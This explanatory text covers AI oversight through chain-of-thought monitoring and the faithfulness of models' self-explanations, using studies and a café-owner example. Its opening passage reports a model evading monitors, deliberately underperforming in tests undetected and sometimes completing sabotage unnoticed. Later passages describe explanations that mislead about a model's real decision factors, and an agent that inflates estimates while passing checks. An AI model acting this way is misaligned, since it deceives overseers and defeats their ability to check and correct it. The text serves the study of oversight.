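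In 2025, Anthropic wrote in its model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that year describing chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning inside ordinary text, and thinks the risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

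These findings mostly show what Astra can do when told to evade monitoring. OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks rules less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of that improvement could come from Astra writing down less of its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

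Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing it down. Some AI safety experts worry more about later models than about Astra. They told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy and extend the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

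### Predicting choices in new cases

A supervisor can test an explanation without knowing how the model works internally, by checking whether it helps her predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit, and explained its answers. Other language models then predicted its answers to similar cases, with and without the explanation. The new cases came from real data and usually differed from the original in at most two features. The researchers measured

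gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the café owner predicts 70 of 100 new orders correctly without an explanation and 79 with one, the explanation removes nine of her 30 mistakes, a gain of 30%. The models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain information about its decisions that an outside observer cannot easily infer.

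Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the new case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Sex, race and age were not generally the features that made explanations misleading, although such cases may suggest that models conceal prejudice. In an income prediction task, explanations were more often misleading when the new case changed the person's education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mainly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter most. This problem resembles that of the constitutions that listed principles without their weights.

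People can benefit from models' explanations too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy improved, although practice may account for part of the gain. Language models that judged the same kind of question also improved, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The stronger judge gained less because it already predicted better without explanations.

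All these tests used questions with two possible answers. Orders over a month vary more, and earlier purchases affect later ones, so an explanation may be less useful there.

The owner can use the same new orders to test whether the agent understood her and whether it explained itself well. She writes down what she would buy and what she expects the agent to buy, then lets it choose. If she predicted its choices correctly but disagrees with them, it explained itself well but misunderstood her. If it makes the choices she wanted but not the ones she expected, it understood her but explained itself badly. She should look at its actual choices and not just ask it what she wants, since it may answer correctly and still choose differently.

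### Which remedy reduces which loss

| Remedy | Loss it reduces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test the agent on unseen cases | Words that the two sides understand differently | Rare mistakes, and cases nobody thinks to include |
| Add examples | Coarse words and concepts without words | Features that always occur together |
| Have the agent ask when a rule is silent | Considerations left unsaid | Misunderstandings the agent is confident about |
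| Keep uncertainty about the stated objective | Objectives written with only familiar situations in mind | Missed opportunities, and possibilities the agent never considers |
| Shorten the horizon | The accumulated cost of any mistake the supervisor notices | Mistakes that look harmless at each review |

Testing on unseen cases works best when mistakes are common. The agent gets 28 of the 200 orders wrong, so 20 randomly chosen test orders have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. If it got only one order in 200 wrong, the chance would be under 10%. The owner can do better by writing cases where the possible readings conflict, but she has to think of those readings first.

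Examples can correct the agent's idea of "local" without a definition if they separate the two meanings. One purchase of local food from a distant firm, at a slightly higher price, would teach the agent more than a hundred purchases of local food from nearby firms would. Those hundred would add nothing, just as more rankings stopped helping in the experiments by Mahmud and colleagues.

An agent should ask a question when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of interrupting the owner. If a wrong order costs £40 and a question takes £5 of the owner's time, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 12.5%. It can only do this if it recognises its doubt, so an agent that is sure "local" refers to the firm's address will never ask, even if it is wrong.

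An agent that kept both meanings open would have a reason to ask which was intended, and until it had an answer it could choose food that was both grown and sold nearby. Inverse reward design takes this approach, treating a stated objective as evidence of what someone wants. The owner would pay more or have less choice in the meantime. Delivery times would remain a problem, because the agent can only be uncertain between possibilities it represents.

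Shorter horizons limit the damage without identifying its cause. Suppose the owner reviews the orders each week and has a 50% chance each time of discovering and correcting the misunderstanding. She can expect about 13 wrong orders instead of 28. If she never notices the problem, weekly reviews prevent none of them. Reviews can also give her false confidence, because an objective that omits something important may produce good results at first.

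These remedies address misunderstandings but are much weaker against an agent with different aims. An agent that favours large orders could answer test cases correctly, ask harmless questions and still inflate its estimates. The owner would do better to compare the estimates with sales records, or to find an agent whose developer earns no commission.

### The case for and against relying on explanations

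Supervisors often have little besides an agent's explanation to go on before it acts. The café owner can't read the agent's weights, and by the time she has watched a month of purchases, she has paid for the mistakes. An explanation can reveal a problem in a situation that hasn't happened yet, as it did with the dog. The prediction tests show that current models' explanations contain information about their choices, and even models with an incentive to mislead revealed more than theory predicts.

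Explanations are least reliable where a supervisor has no other way to check the AI system. If a feature is missing from their shared vocabulary, neither the supervisor nor the system will mention it. Extra detail also makes people more willing to believe wrong answers. And if developers reward explanations that supervisors accept, training will favour acceptable explanations whether or not they are accurate. Astra's reduced monitorability also suggests that reasoning a supervisor can read today may not remain as useful in the next model.

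An alarming explanation is usually stronger evidence about an agent's objective than a reassuring one. Suppose one agent in ten has a seriously wrong objective, and 60% of explanations from these agents are alarming, compared with 5% from the others. An alarming explanation then raises the chance that an agent's objective is seriously wrong from 10% to 57%, while a reassuring one lowers it to 4.5%.

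If a newer agent leaves more out, so that its reports reveal a wrong objective only 20% of the time, a reassuring report lowers the chance of a wrong objective from 10% to just 8.6%. An alarming report raises it to 31%, which is still enough to act on. So a supervisor has good reason to keep reading explanations for signs of trouble, even when they are too unreliable to justify giving the agent more freedom. To justify more freedom, she needs evidence the agent did not write, such as the owner's invoices and sales records.
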